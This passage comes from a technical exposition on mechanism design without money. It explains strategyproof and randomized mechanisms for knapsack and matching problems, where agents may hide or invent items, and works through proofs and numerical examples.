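2. Otherwise, find the largest item that does not clash with any smaller item of another agent. Call it i*.
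3. Keep i* and every item that fits beside it, and leave out the rest.
4. Fill the knapsack with the kept items, larger ones first, cutting the last one to fit. Each agent's quota is the space its items take up. Pack each agent's best set of items that fits into its quota.

Step 2 always finds an item, because the smallest item has no smaller ones to clash with. If two items have the same size, a fixed rule determines which one counts as larger. In step 4, agents can fill their quotas with any of their items, including those the mechanism left out in step 3.

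With items of size 6, 5 and 4.5 again and β = 0.618, the individual optima are 6 and 4.5. Both are below 6.18, so the mechanism moves on to step 2. The 6 does not fit with agent 2's 4.5, but the 5 does, so i* is the 5. The mechanism packs the 5 and the 4.5 for a total of 9.5, which is optimal.

If agent 1 hides the 5, the 6 still clashes with the 4.5, so i* is now the 4.5. The 6 does not fit beside it, which leaves agent 1 with a quota of 0. The mechanism packs only the 4.5, so agent 1 gets nothing instead of 5. If agent 1 hides the 6, i* is still the 5 and nothing changes.

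### How hiding an item changes the quotas

The test in step 1 is safe because the capacity is fixed. An agent that hides items can only lower its own individual optimum and cannot affect anyone else's. We still need to show that an agent cannot raise its quota by hiding items when the test fails. The lemma on hidden items from the opening section lets us consider one hidden item at a time.

In the basic quota mechanism, hiding an item only shortens the queue for everyone else. In FitTwo, it can also change i*, and therefore which items are kept. Some of the other agents' items may then be dropped, which might seem to leave more room for the agent who hid the item.

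The proof rules this out by comparing the kept sets before and after the change. Line up agent 1's kept items from largest to smallest, and do the same for all the other agents' kept items together. The old kept set dominates the new one for agent 1 if two conditions hold:

- Agent 1 had at least as many kept items before as after, and each was at least as large as the one now in the same position.
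- The other agents had at most as many kept items before as after, and each was at most as large as the one now in the same position.

If the old set dominates the new one, agent 1's quota cannot have risen. We can make the change in two stages. We first replace only agent 1's kept items with the new, smaller ones. This cannot increase the space taken up ahead of any other item in the queue, so the other agents' quotas cannot fall. Since the total amount filled cannot rise, agent 1's quota cannot rise. We then replace the other agents' items with the new, larger ones. This can only push agent 1's items further back, so its quota cannot rise at this stage either.

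It remains to show that the old kept set always dominates the new one for the agent who hides an item. There are four cases, depending on whose item i* is and what replaces it:

- The owner of i* hides a different item. Then i* stays the same, and the kept set loses at most the hidden item.
- An agent who does not own i* hides an item. Then either i* stays the same or a larger item of the same owner replaces it.
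- The owner of i* hides i* itself, and a larger item becomes the new i*. This item belongs to another agent. It joins the kept set, and at most one smaller item of its owner drops out.
- The owner of i* hides i* itself, and a smaller item becomes the new i*. This is always the next item in order of size, and the rest of the kept set stays the same.

The table gives an example of each case, in the same order, with capacity 10 and β = 0.618. Before the change, i* is always the item of size 5, and the kept items have sizes 5, 4.5 and 1.

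| Hiding agent's items | Other agent's items | Hidden item | New i* | New kept items | Hiding agent's quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 5 | 4.5, 1 | 6 | 5 | 5, 4.5, 1 | stays at 5 |
| 4.5, 1 | 6, 5 | 4.5 | 6 | 6, 1 | falls from 5 to 1 |
| 5, 1 | 6, 4.5 | 5 | 6 | 6, 1 | falls from 5.5 to 1 |
| 6, 5 | 4.5, 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5, 1 | falls from 5 to 0 |

### One case in full

The proof uses two facts about clashes.

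**Every item larger than i\* clashes with it.** Step 2 did not choose the next item above i\* in order of size, so that item clashes with some smaller item of another agent. This smaller item is no larger than i\*, because no item lies between i\* and the next one. The next item therefore clashes with i\* too, and so does every larger item.

**Any two left-out items clash with each other.** Both clash with i*. If one is larger than i*, the other clashes with it too. If both are smaller than i*, they must belong to the owner of i*, because i* does not clash with anyone else's smaller items. The test in step 1 failed, so i* is smaller than βC, and each of the two items must be larger than (1 − β)C to clash with it. Together they are larger than 2(1 − β)C, which is at least βC when β is at most 2/3. If they fitted together, their owner would have passed the test, so they must clash.

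Now suppose that agent 1 owns i* and agent 2 hides one of its own items. i* still does not clash with any smaller item of another agent, because there are fewer items. If i* is still the largest item with this property, the kept set loses at most the hidden item, so the old set dominates the new one for agent 2.

Otherwise, a larger item j* takes the place of i*. It clashes with i*, as every item larger than i* does. But j* does not clash with any smaller item of another agent, so j* and i* must both belong to agent 1. The kept set therefore loses i* and gains j*.

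No other item enters or leaves, apart from the one that agent 2 hid. An item that fits beside j* also fits beside i*, which is smaller, so the mechanism kept it before. An item that clashes with j* is now left out, and so is i*. Any two left-out items clash, so this item clashes with i* and the mechanism left it out before as well. (The test still fails on the shorter list, so the fact about left-out items applies to it.)

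Agent 2 has thus lost at most one item from the kept set, and agent 1 has exchanged one item for a larger one. The old set dominates the new one for agent 2. Since agent 2's quota cannot rise and it has one item fewer to choose from, it cannot get a better set.

### The guarantee

If the test in step 1 passes, the mechanism fills at least a fraction β of the capacity. The optimum can't exceed the capacity, so the mechanism achieves at least a fraction β of the optimum.

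If the test fails and the kept items do not all fit together, the quotas achieve more than 2/3. Item i* is the largest kept item, by the fact about larger items. The next largest fits beside it, so at least two items go in whole. The cut item is no larger than either of them, so the part of it that goes in takes up less than 1/3 of the capacity. The whole items therefore fill more than 2/3, and each agent can pack its own whole items into its quota.

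In the remaining case, the test fails and the kept items all fit together. The mechanism then packs at least their total value. If the optimum uses only kept items, the mechanism achieves it. Otherwise, the optimum contains exactly one left-out item k, because left-out items clash with each other, and it does not contain i*, because k clashes with i*. At worst, the mechanism packs i* where the optimum packs k, so its share of the optimum is at least the size of i* divided by the size of k. Since the test failed, k is smaller than βC. Since k and i* clash, i* is larger than (1 − β)C. The share is therefore more than (1 − β)/β.

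Since β is at most 2/3, the guarantee of FitTwo is

min(β, (1 − β)/β).

As β rises, the first term grows and the second shrinks. They are equal when β² + β = 1, the same equation that set the threshold of Pacify-the-Liar. The positive solution is 1/φ, about 0.618. The guarantee would be 0.55 with β = 0.55 and 1/2 with β = 2/3.

With β = 0.618 and capacity 10, both branches can come close to this figure:

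- Suppose agent 1 owns items of size 6.19 and 6.1, and agent 2 owns one of size 3.9. The 6.19 passes the test, so the mechanism packs it alone, although the 6.1 and the 3.9 would fill the knapsack. It achieves 61.9%.
- Suppose agent 1 owns only an item of size 6.17 and agent 2 owns one of size 3.84. The 6.17 just fails the test and clashes with the 3.84, so the mechanism packs the 3.84. It achieves 62.2%.

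These arguments hold for any number of agents. Feigenbaum and Johnson asked whether additional strategic agents make the achievable guarantee worse. For deterministic mechanisms under unit density, they do not, because a single strategic agent already limits the guarantee to 0.618, and FitTwo reaches 0.618 when every agent is strategic.

### RandomizedFit: a lottery that guarantees 2/3

A randomized mechanism can do better than any deterministic mechanism here. With probability 2/3, RandomizedFit runs FitTwo with β = 2/3, and with probability 1/3 it runs a mechanism called LargeFit.

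LargeFit also packs the best individual optimum if it fills at least 2/3 of the capacity. Otherwise, it finds the largest item and keeps all of its owner's items, plus the other agents' items that fit beside the largest item. It then computes quotas from the kept items as FitTwo does, with larger items first.

An agent cannot raise its quota under LargeFit by hiding items. If it hides an item other than the largest one, the kept set loses at most that item. If it hides the largest item, the next largest one takes its place. All of the agent's items were already in the kept set, so the agent cannot gain any there. The other agents cannot lose any, because everything that fitted beside the old largest item also fits beside the new one. In both cases, the old kept set dominates the new one.

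The two mechanisms are weak on different instances. FitTwo can discard a large item in favour of one about half its size, while LargeFit always packs at least the largest item's value. LargeFit does badly when the largest item takes up just over half the capacity and doesn't fit alongside either item of a high-value pair, but FitTwo leaves such an item out. The table gives an example of each weakness and then the running example, all with capacity 10.

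| Agent 1's items | Agent 2's items | Optimum | FitTwo, β = 2/3 | LargeFit | Expected total | Share of optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.6 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 4.53 | 69% |
| 5.1, 4.95 | 4.92 | 9.87 | 9.87 | 5.1 | 8.28 | 84% |
| 6, 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 6 | 8.33 | 88% |

In the running example, an honest agent 1 expects 2/3 · 5 + 1/3 · 6, or about 5.33. If it hid the 5, it would get nothing from FitTwo and 6 from LargeFit, so it would expect only 2.

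### Why the lottery never falls below 2/3

If an agent passes the test, both mechanisms fill at least 2/3 of the capacity. Now suppose no agent passes, and let m be the size of the largest item. In the formulas below, i* also stands for the size of item i*.

In the first case, all the items that FitTwo keeps fit together. If the optimum uses only kept items, FitTwo achieves it, and running FitTwo with probability 2/3 is enough by itself. Otherwise, the optimum consists of one left-out item, worth at most m, and some of the kept items other than i*. If r is the total value of all the kept items other than i*, then the optimum is worth at most m + r, FitTwo packs at least i* + r, and LargeFit packs at least m.

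No item is as large as 2C/3, and i* clashes with the left-out item, so i* is larger than C/3. It is therefore also larger than m/2. The expected total is at least

(2/3) · (i* + r) + (1/3) · m ≥ (2/3) · (m/2 + r) + (1/3) · m = (2/3) · (m + r),

which is at least 2/3 of the optimum.

If the kept items do not all fit together, FitTwo packs i* and at least one more whole item. The part of the cut item that goes in is smaller than that other item, so it takes up less than half of the space that i* leaves. FitTwo therefore packs more than (C + i*)/2. If i* + m is greater than C, the expected total is more than

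(2/3) · (C + i*)/2 + (1/3) · m = (C + i* + m)/3 > (2/3) · C.

If i* + m is at most C, then i* must be the largest item, because it clashes with every larger item. No item then takes up more than half the capacity, so no two items clash. Both mechanisms therefore keep every item and compute the same quotas, which achieve more than 2/3, as in the analysis of FitTwo.

A better analysis could not raise the bound for this lottery. If agent 1 owns an item that takes up just under 2/3 of the capacity, agent 2 owns one that takes up just over 1/3, and the two don't fit together, then FitTwo achieves about half of the optimum and LargeFit achieves all of it, so the lottery's average is close to 2/3.

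### What randomness adds

RandomizedFit guarantees 0.667, while no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee more than 0.618. Randomness therefore improves the best possible guarantee under unit density, whatever the number of agents. This was already known for two agents with arbitrary densities because of the Equal-Utility mechanism. In 2026, Cembrano and colleagues found a similar gap between randomized and deterministic mechanisms for matchings with two agents.

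RandomizedFit's guarantee is slightly higher than Equal-Utility's 0.657 and matches that of the earlier mechanism combining the better individual optimum with the equal lottery. But those two mechanisms work only for two agents and are strategyproof only in expectation. RandomizedFit is universally strategyproof, because FitTwo and LargeFit are each strategyproof and the random choice between them does not depend on the agents' reports.

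The best guarantee for lotteries under unit density is still unknown. The ceiling for mechanisms that are strategyproof in expectation is 0.917, as in the general case. For universally strategyproof mechanisms, the earlier ceiling of 0.8 still applies, which leaves a gap from 0.667 to 0.8. The proof of that ceiling still works when agent 1 has items worth 2 and 1.99, agent 2 has an item worth 1, and the capacity is 2.99, provided that the 1.99 approaches 2 and the capacity increases with it.

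### Why FitTwo does not solve the general knapsack

The dominance argument and the fact that every item larger than i* clashes with i* both carry over to arbitrary densities, because they depend only on the items' sizes. But three other steps of the proof need value to equal size.

The test in step 1 compares an agent's value with the capacity, which is an upper bound on the optimum only under unit density. With arbitrary densities, a designer could use the sum of the individual optima instead, which agents cannot manipulate to their advantage. But failing the test would not show how much space an agent's items can fill. The proof that left-out items clash needs this link between value and space, because it uses the fact that two items that together fill a share β of the capacity are valuable enough to pass the test. Without this fact, the argument that agents cannot gain by hiding items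 also fails.

The quotas also lose their guarantee, because filling 2/3 of the knapsack yields 2/3 of the optimum only if every unit of space is worth the same. With arbitrary densities, putting larger items first can fill the knapsack with items of little value.

The most damaging change concerns i*. Under unit density, an item that clashes with a large item must itself be fairly valuable, but in general it may be almost worthless. Take a knapsack of capacity 10 and three items:

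| Owner | Size | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| agent 2 | 6.1 | 10 |
| agent 1 | 6 | 9.9 |
| agent 2 | 5 | 0.01 |

The individual optima are worth 9.9 and 10, so a test against their sum fails for both agents. The item of size 6.1 conflicts with agent 1's item, which conflicts with agent 2's item of size 5. The item of size 5 is therefore i*, whether the mechanism ranks items by size or by value. Neither of the other items fits beside it, so the mechanism packs a value of 0.01 out of a possible 10.

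## When agents can invent items

The mechanisms described so far only have to stop agents from leaving items out. In this section, agents report everything they own but can also add items that do not exist. Only the real items in the knapsack count towards the agents' and the designer's value.

As the opening section showed, an invented item can get a real one into the knapsack. In the first example in Feigenbaum and Johnson, the capacity is 1, agent 1 owns an item of size 1/2 and value 3/4, and agent 2 owns an item of size 1 and value 1. If agent 1 invents a copy of its item, the pair appears to be worth 3/2 and replaces agent 2's item in the apparent optimum, so the real total value falls from 1 to 3/4.

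### The limits: nothing without chance, half with it

Inventing costs the designer more than hiding does. Feigenbaum and Johnson prove that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism guarantees any fixed share of the optimum, and that no randomised one guarantees more than 1/2. Both proofs use a knapsack of capacity 1 and a large whole number M:

- Agent 1 reports M² tiny items, each of size 1/M² and value 1/M.
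- Agent 2 owns one large item of size 1 and value 1.

The tiny items fill the knapsack exactly and are worth M together. The large item does not fit alongside even one of them. With M = 10, there are 100 tiny items worth 0.1 each, or 10 in total, while the large item is worth 1.

A deterministic mechanism that packs no tiny item from this long list gets a total value of at most 1, when M is possible. Suppose instead that it packs some tiny item j. If agent 1 really owned only j, it could invent the rest of the list to get j into the knapsack. A strategyproof mechanism must therefore also pack j when agent 1 honestly reports j alone. The large item must then stay out, so the total is 1/M when 1 is possible. In both cases the mechanism gets at most 1/M of the best possible total, and this fraction can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a large M.

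For a lottery, let q be the highest probability with which it packs any single tiny item from the long list, and let j be an item with that probability. The tiny items contribute at most qM on average. The large item contributes at most 1 − q, because it cannot go in together with j. A guarantee of α therefore requires

qM + (1 − q) ≥ αM.

If agent 1 owns only j, a strategyproof lottery must still pack j with probability at least q, so the guarantee also requires

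q/M + (1 − q) ≥ α.

The first condition means that q(1 − 1/M) is at least α − 1/M, and the second means that it is at most 1 − α. Together they give

α ≤ 1/2 + 1/(2M).

The ceiling is 0.55 for M = 10 and 0.505 for M = 100, so any given guarantee above 1/2 fails once M is large enough.

As with hiding, these limits hold even if only one agent is dishonest. But the proofs assume that there is no penalty for inventing items. If the designer packs the long list, agent 1 may be responsible for thousands of items it cannot deliver, and a penalty for each would make the lie unprofitable. Chen and colleagues note that their mechanisms for packing at most one item per agent still work when undeliverable items carry a penalty.

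### Half-Greedy

Feigenbaum and Johnson's lottery, Half-Greedy, reaches the limit of 1/2. It replaces RandomizedGreedy's quotas with plain greedy packing, so it packs either the greedy set or only the most valuable item, each with probability 1/2. The proof of RandomizedGreedy's guarantee applies unchanged because it counts only the items that greedy packing takes whole.

Half-Greedy is universally strategyproof against inventing items, because inventing never helps an agent whether the mechanism runs plain greedy or packs the most valuable item. Plain greedy packs an item exactly when that item and everything ahead of it in the queue fit together. Invented items can only lengthen the queue, so any real item packed with them would also be packed without them. When the mechanism packs the most valuable item, an invented item can only take the place of a real one.

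Without payments, comparing the two outcomes and picking the better one, as an auction in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) does, would reward agents for inventing items. Suppose M = 10 and agent 1 owns just one tiny item. If it is honest, the large item wins because it is worth 1 and the tiny item is worth 0.1. If it invents ten more tiny items, the greedy set appears to be worth 1.1 and wins, so agent 1 gets 0.1 instead of nothing.

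Greedy packing stops at the first item that does not fit, and this rule also matters. Feigenbaum and Johnson show this with a variant called Bad-Greedy, which skips that item and tries the next. Suppose a knapsack has capacity 1, agent 1 owns an item of size 1 and value 1, and agent 2 owns an item of size 1/2 and value 1/4. Agent 1's item is denser, so it goes in first and fills the knapsack. Now agent 2 invents an item of size 1/2 and value 1, which is denser still. Bad-Greedy packs the invented item, skips agent 1's item and fills the remaining half with agent 2's real item, so agent 2 gains 1/4. Plain greedy would have stopped at agent 1's item and left agent 2 with nothing.

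The queue argument works for any fixed order of the items, so the designer can pack them from largest to smallest and stop at the first that does not fit. That item is no larger than any already packed, so the knapsack is more than half full. Under unit density, this guarantees 1/2 without a lottery. The deterministic limit of zero therefore depends on items having very different densities, like the tiny items that are M times as dense as the large one.

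### Known density, unknown size

Feigenbaum and Johnson also study a variant in which each agent owns one item. Everybody knows each item's density, but only the owner knows its size, and therefore its value. Half-Greedy fails here because an agent can exaggerate the size of its item to make it look like the most valuable one.

They repair it by replacing the most valuable item with the first item that plain greedy leaves out. If all the items fit, this second branch packs nothing. Each item is then packed with probability 1/2 if the items ahead of it fit into the knapsack, and 0 otherwise. An item's own reported size doesn't affect this probability, so its owner has no reason to lie. The guarantee is again 1/2. If the second branch instead packed everything when all the items fit, agents could understate their items' sizes to raise the probability from 1/2 to 1.

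Misreporting sizes leads to the same limits as inventing items. An agent whose dense item has size 1/M² can claim that the item has size 1, and an agent whose item has size 1 can claim that it has size 1/M², so a strategyproof mechanism must pack the item with the same probability in both cases. The earlier calculation then applies with a rival item of size 1 and value 1. A lottery can guarantee 1/2, while a deterministic mechanism can guarantee nothing.

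### What happens when agents hide items under Half-Greedy

Plain greedy packing prevents agents from gaining by inventing items, but not by hiding them. Invented items lengthen the queue ahead of the agent's real items. Hiding a dense item shortens the queue, which may let one of the agent's larger items fit.

Hiding items can lead the agents to keep changing their reports in response to each other, with neither settling on one. In an example adapted from Feigenbaum and Johnson, a knapsack has capacity 10, and each agent owns a small item of size 2.6 and a large item of size 5. Agent 1's small item is worth 2 and its large item 3.01, while agent 2's are worth 1.99 and 3. The small items are denser than the large ones, and agent 1's item comes first in each pair of the same size.

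| Agent 1 reports | Agent 2 reports | Agent 1 expects | Agent 2 expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both items | both items | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| large item only | both items | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| large item only | large item only | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| both items | large item only | 4.0 | 0 |

In every row, one agent would do better by switching to the report in the next row, and from the last row agent 2 would return to the first. The agents can reach an equilibrium only by choosing their reports at random. In one equilibrium, agent 1 reports both items about a third of the time, and agent 2 does so about two thirds of the time. Their expected values are then about 3 and 1, for a total of about 4. The optimum is the two large items, worth 6.01, so the equilibrium achieves 67% of it. If both agents were honest, Half-Greedy would achieve only 58%.

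The agents' hiding does not hurt the total here, and this is not a coincidence. Feigenbaum and Johnson prove that every Bayes–Nash equilibrium under Half-Greedy achieves at least half of the optimum in expectation. In such an equilibrium, each agent knows its own items and the probability distribution from which everyone's items come, and no agent can raise its expected value by changing only its own strategy.

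The proof starts from the fact that hiding items never hurts the other agents. Hiding shortens the queue, so the others' packed items all stay packed and their most valuable item faces less competition. If an agent in an equilibrium instead reported all its items while the others kept hiding theirs, it would get at least as much as if everyone were honest. Its equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, or it would switch. So every agent expects at least as much in equilibrium as under universal honesty, which yields half of the optimum.

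The price of anarchy, the ratio between the optimum and the worst equilibrium, is at most 2 here. The designer doesn't need to know the distribution to run the mechanism. In the 2017 version, Feigenbaum and Johnson extend the result to coarse correlated equilibria, in which agents know each other's items exactly and none can gain by committing to a fixed report.

This is still a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. An honest agent under a strategyproof mechanism needs no information about the others, but here each agent has to predict what the others will hide, and the table shows how easily a good reply becomes a bad one. If the agents misjudge each other, they are not in equilibrium and the theorem does not apply. With uncertain items, the guarantee also holds only on average over the distribution, so the mechanism may do worse than half on some draws.

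*Funding Games* (Bar-Noy, Gai and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar result for dividing identical units of a resource. Each agent requests a number of units and states what they are worth to it. It can understate this value but not inflate it, because the funder checks the claim. (Feigenbaum and Johnson describe these agents as maximising the size of what they receive, but in the original model they maximise its value.) If the funder solves the knapsack problem optimally, all the agents may request every unit, and one agent then gets them all. If the funder instead serves the requests with the highest value per unit first, and cuts the last one to fit, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimal value, provided each additional unit is worth no more to an agent than the one before. Splitting the units over k rounds raises this guarantee to k/(k + 1), or 3/4 for three rounds, but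 only if the agents treat each round as the last.

### Spiteful inventions

When agents can both hide and invent items, the result on equilibria needs another condition. Under Half-Greedy, an agent never gains by inventing items but may lose nothing either, and the invented items can greatly harm others.

Suppose the capacity is 10, agent 1 owns an item of size 1 and value 1, and agent 2 owns an item of size 9 and value 8. If both agents report honestly, the greedy branch packs both items and the other packs only agent 2's, so the expected total is 8.5. If agent 1 invents an item of size 9 and value 9, it displaces agent 2's item in both branches. Agent 1 still expects 0.5, and neither agent can do better by changing its report, so this is an equilibrium. But the expected total falls to 0.5 out of a possible 9. In larger versions of this example, which comes from Feigenbaum and Johnson, the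 expected share of the possible value approaches zero.

They exclude such cases by assuming that agents do not make malicious reports. A report is malicious if the agent could make another report that is never worse for any agent, whatever the others own and report, and is sometimes better for at least one. Leaving out invented items never hurts anyone under Half-Greedy, so any report whose invented items could change which real items go in is malicious. Without malicious reports, invented items have no effect, and the proof for hiding items applies. Agents who care even slightly about the total when their own value is unaffected would meet this condition.

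### Honesty against both lies

When agents can both hide and invent items, the best possible guarantee for a strategyproof mechanism is 1/2. Both versions of Feigenbaum and Johnson's paper leave open whether any constant guarantee is possible in this setting. The later work by Cembrano and colleagues, including their 2026 paper, considers only hiding.

For two agents, tossing a coin to choose between their individual optima is enough, because invented items could only displace real ones from the winner's set. But with n agents, choosing one agent's optimum at random guarantees only a 1/n approximation.

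Quotas do better with many agents, but an agent can gain by inventing items. Suppose the capacity is 10, agent 1 owns an item of size 4.5 and value 4.5, and agent 2 owns an item of size 6 and value 12. Agent 2's item is denser, so it comes first and leaves agent 1 a quota of 4, which is too small for its item. If agent 1 invents two items, each of size 5.1 and value 15.3, these come first and raise its quota to 10. The two invented items do not fit together, so agent 1's best set is one of them plus its real item, which gives it a value of 4.5 instead of nothing.

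The problem is that agent 1's own report determines how much space it gets. A modified rule avoids this by letting an agent have a set of its items only if the set fits into the knapsack together with every item the other agents report that is denser than the set's least dense item. A fixed rule breaks ties in density. The mechanism packs each agent's most valuable permitted set.

These sets always fit together. If the least dense item that the mechanism packs belongs to agent 1, then everything packed for the others is denser, so the mechanism permitted agent 1's set only because it fits beside all of those items.

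Honesty is optimal because the others' reports alone determine which sets an agent may receive. If an agent lies and receives a set that includes invented items, the real items in that set also form a permitted set, so the agent could have received them, or something better, by reporting honestly.

The rule also packs at least as much value as plain greedy, because an agent's items in the greedy set form a permitted set, since all the denser items are also in the greedy set. By the same argument as for Half-Greedy, a lottery that uses this rule with probability 1/2 and otherwise packs the most valuable item guarantees 1/2. The lottery is universally strategyproof against both lies for any number of agents, and by the limit for inventing, no strategyproof lottery can do better.

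In the example, agent 1's item of size 4.5 never fits beside agent 2's item of size 6, whatever agent 1 invents. But agent 1's two invented items would still keep agent 2's item out, and agent 1 would lose nothing by inventing them. The lottery removes any gain from lying, but a designer who fears that agents will lie out of spite would still need penalties.

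## Matchings and other assignment problems

Constraints other than limited capacity can also prevent a designer from taking every item. Suppose the teams in a company propose projects that each need two employees, and each employee has time for only one project. The employees are the vertices of a graph and the projects are its edges. The company can select any matching, which is a set of edges that share no vertex. Each edge belongs to one agent, here a team, and an agent's value is the total worth of its own selected edges. Agents can hide edges but not invent them, and a hidden edge is worth nothing to its owner.

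Whether a strategyproof mechanism can be optimal depends on the constraint. If the company only limited the number of projects from each department, it could take the most valuable projects first and skip any that would exceed a limit. Chen and colleagues show that this method is both optimal and strategyproof whenever the feasible sets form a matroid, which means that any feasible set can be extended with some item from any larger feasible set. If an agent hides a selected item, at most one other item replaces it, and the replacement is worth no more. Matchings do not form a matroid. In a path of three edges, the two outer edges form a matching, but neither can be added to the smaller matching that contains only the middle edge.

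### A ring of six edges

Cembrano and colleagues (2026) prove that when every edge is worth 1, no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee more than 2/3 of the optimum. They use a cycle of six edges, numbered 1 to 6 in order. Suppose agent 1 owns edges 4, 5 and 6, and agent 2 owns edges 1, 2 and 3. The only matchings with three edges are the odd-numbered edges and the even-numbered edges. Agent 1 owns two of the three even edges, and agent 2 owns two of the three odd edges.

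To guarantee more than 2/3, a mechanism must select three edges whenever possible. If it selects the odd edges on the ring, agent 1 gets 1 but can get 2 by hiding edge 5, because the only matching of three edges on the remaining path consists of the even edges. If the mechanism selects the even edges on the ring, agent 2 can get 2 in the same way by hiding edge 2. A strategyproof mechanism must therefore select at most two edges on the ring or on one of the two paths.

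A lottery can lose less. The agents' expected values on the ring add up to at most 3, so one of them, say agent 1, expects at most 1.5. When agent 1 hides edge 5, a strategyproof lottery must still keep that agent's expected value at or below 1.5. The lottery can therefore select the three even edges, which are worth 2 to agent 1, with probability at most 3/4. Otherwise it selects at most two edges, so the expected total is at most 2.75 out of 3. This gives a limit of 11/12, or about 0.9167, slightly below the limit of 0.9173 for knapsack lotteries.

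The upper bound for universally strategyproof lotteries is lower, at 8/9. Each deterministic rule in the lottery loses at least one edge on the ring or on one of the two paths. The expected losses on these three graphs therefore add up to at least one edge, so on at least one graph the expected loss is at least a third of an edge out of 3.

### Serving one agent first

A simple mechanism, which Cembrano and colleagues call GreedyByAgent, serves the agents in a fixed order and selects as many of each agent's edges as still fit. No agent can influence what earlier agents receive, so hiding edges never helps. The mechanism guarantees a 1/2-approximation because no further edge fits at the end. Every edge of an optimal matching is therefore either selected or shares a vertex with a selected edge, and each selected edge has only two vertices.

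GreedyByAgent commits to particular edges too early. Suppose a path consists of edges x, y and z, in that order, and agent 1 owns x and y. Agent 1 can have just one of them and does not care which, but only y would block agent 2's edge z. Cembrano and colleagues therefore reserve a number of edges for the first agent without fixing which ones, and use that freedom to help the other.

The choice of the first agent matters too. If agent 1 owns the middle edge of a three-edge path and agent 2 the outer ones, serving agent 1 first yields one edge instead of two. With two agents, the following version avoids this:

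1. Find the largest matching that each agent could form from its own edges. The agent with the larger one goes first, and a fixed rule breaks ties.
2. Among all matchings that give the first agent that many edges, select one that gives the other agent as many as possible.

The first agent gets the most it could ever get. The second agent cannot go first by hiding edges, because hiding edges can only shrink its largest matching. It also cannot change how many edges the mechanism reserves for the first agent, so hiding edges only removes options it might have liked.

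The guarantee comes from comparing the mechanism's matching M with an optimal matching O. Let p be the agent that goes first, and let |M| be the number of edges in M. Removing the edges that M and O share leaves cycles and paths on which edges of M and O alternate. O can have more edges than M only on a path that starts and ends with an edge of O, where O has j + 1 edges and M has j.

Suppose p owned at least j of these j + 1 edges. Replacing M's edges on the path with O's would then give p more edges, or the same number and someone else an extra one. The mechanism would have preferred that matching, so p owns at most j − 1 of O's edges on the path. Twice the number of M's edges there, 2j, is therefore at least the number of O's edges plus the number of those that p owns. This also holds wherever M has at least as many edges as O, so overall

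2|M| ≥ |O| + |Oₚ|,

where Oₚ is p's part of O. With two agents, the right side equals 2|O| minus the other agent's part of O. That part is no larger than the other agent's own largest matching, which is no larger than p's, and M contains that many edges of p. So |M| is at least as large as the part subtracted, and adding it to both sides gives 3|M| ≥ 2|O|. The mechanism guarantees 2/3, the most that any deterministic mechanism can.

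On the ring, each agent's own largest matching has two edges. If agent 1 goes first, the mechanism selects the even edges, which is optimal. If agent 2 hides edge 2, agent 1 still gets edges 4 and 6. These block edges 1 and 3, so agent 2 gets nothing.

With three agents, this approach no longer beats GreedyByAgent. If three agents each own one edge of a three-edge path, their largest matchings are all the same size, and the fixed rule may favour the owner of the middle edge.

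A lottery can still improve on 1/2 for any number of agents n. It draws the first agent at random, each with probability 1/n, and the others follow in a fixed order. Each of them gets as many edges as possible without reducing the number that any earlier agent gets. The proof of the inequality still works, and averaging it over all choices of p gives

(|O| + |O|/n)/2 = (n + 1)/(2n) · |O|.

Cembrano and colleagues obtain this guarantee with a random privileged agent. It is 3/4 for two agents, 2/3 for three and 0.55 for ten, and it approaches 1/2 as n grows. The guarantee is exact for two agents because, on the three-edge path with agent 1's edge in the middle, the lottery selects one edge or two with equal probability. Every order gives a strategyproof rule, so the lottery is universally strategyproof. For two agents, the lottery guarantees more than any deterministic mechanism can.

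### When edges differ in worth

The deterministic limit falls to 1/2 when edges have different values. Dughmi and Ghosh (2010) prove this in *Truthful Assignment without Money*, for a model in which each agent is a job and its edges lead to the machines that can run it. Suppose jobs A and B each have value t on machine 1 and 1 on machine 2, with t slightly above 1, and each machine can run one job. To achieve much more than half of the optimum, a mechanism must place both jobs. One of them, say B, then gets machine 2 and a value of 1. If B hides that it can use machine 2, a strategyproof mechanism cannot give it machine 1, so the total is at most t when t + 1 is possible. The ratio t/(t + 1) approaches 1/2 as t approaches 1.

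The same two jobs limit lotteries, but with a larger t. One of the jobs, say B again, expects at most (t + 1)/2. When B hides machine 2, it can get machine 1 with probability at most (t + 1)/(2t). The total is at most t + 1 in that case and at most t otherwise, so the lottery's share is at most

(t + (t + 1)/(2t))/(t + 1).

This is lowest at t = 1 + √2, where it equals √2 − 1/2, or about 0.914 (a ratio of 1.094).

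When each agent is a single job, a deterministic mechanism can guarantee 1/2 of the optimal value by selecting edges from the most valuable to the least, skipping any that no longer fit. A job gets the first of its edges whose machine is still free, and hiding that edge could only get it a later one, which is worth no more. But an agent who can win several edges may gain by hiding one. For example, an agent who owns all of a three-edge path, with a middle edge worth 1.1 and outer edges worth 1 each, gets 1.1 by reporting honestly and 2 by hiding the middle edge. For such agents, Chen and colleagues found a randomized mechanism whose guarantee is proportional to 1/log m, where m is the number of edges. If the designer may select at most one edge per agent, they guarantee 1/3.

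### BucketQuota

Cembrano and colleagues replaced the shrinking guarantee with a constant one, about 0.166 (a ratio of 6.018) for any number of agents. They start from a lottery called BucketQuota, under which agents can still gain by hiding edges, but only by a limited factor. BucketQuota has a parameter b, the base, and works as follows:

1. Divide the possible worths into classes, each reaching from some number to b times that number. A random shift determines where the boundaries lie.
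2. Put each agent's edges from each class into a separate bucket. Rank the buckets by class, highest first, and by a fixed order of the agents within each class.
3. Find a matching with as many edges as possible from the first bucket, then as many as possible from the second, and so on.
4. Keep each edge of this matching with a probability equal to the lower end of its class divided by its worth.

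The last step makes every selected edge in a class contribute the same expected value, namely the lower end of the class. An agent therefore gains nothing by hiding one edge to get a more valuable one from the same bucket. It can still gain edges from lower classes. Take six employees, A to F, in a row, with base 5.7 and agent 2 ahead of agent 1 within each class:

| Edge | Owner | Worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
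| AB | agent 1 | 1 |
| BC | agent 1 | 5.7 |
| CD | agent 1 | 5.7 |
| DE | agent 2 | 1 |
| EF | agent 1 | 1 |

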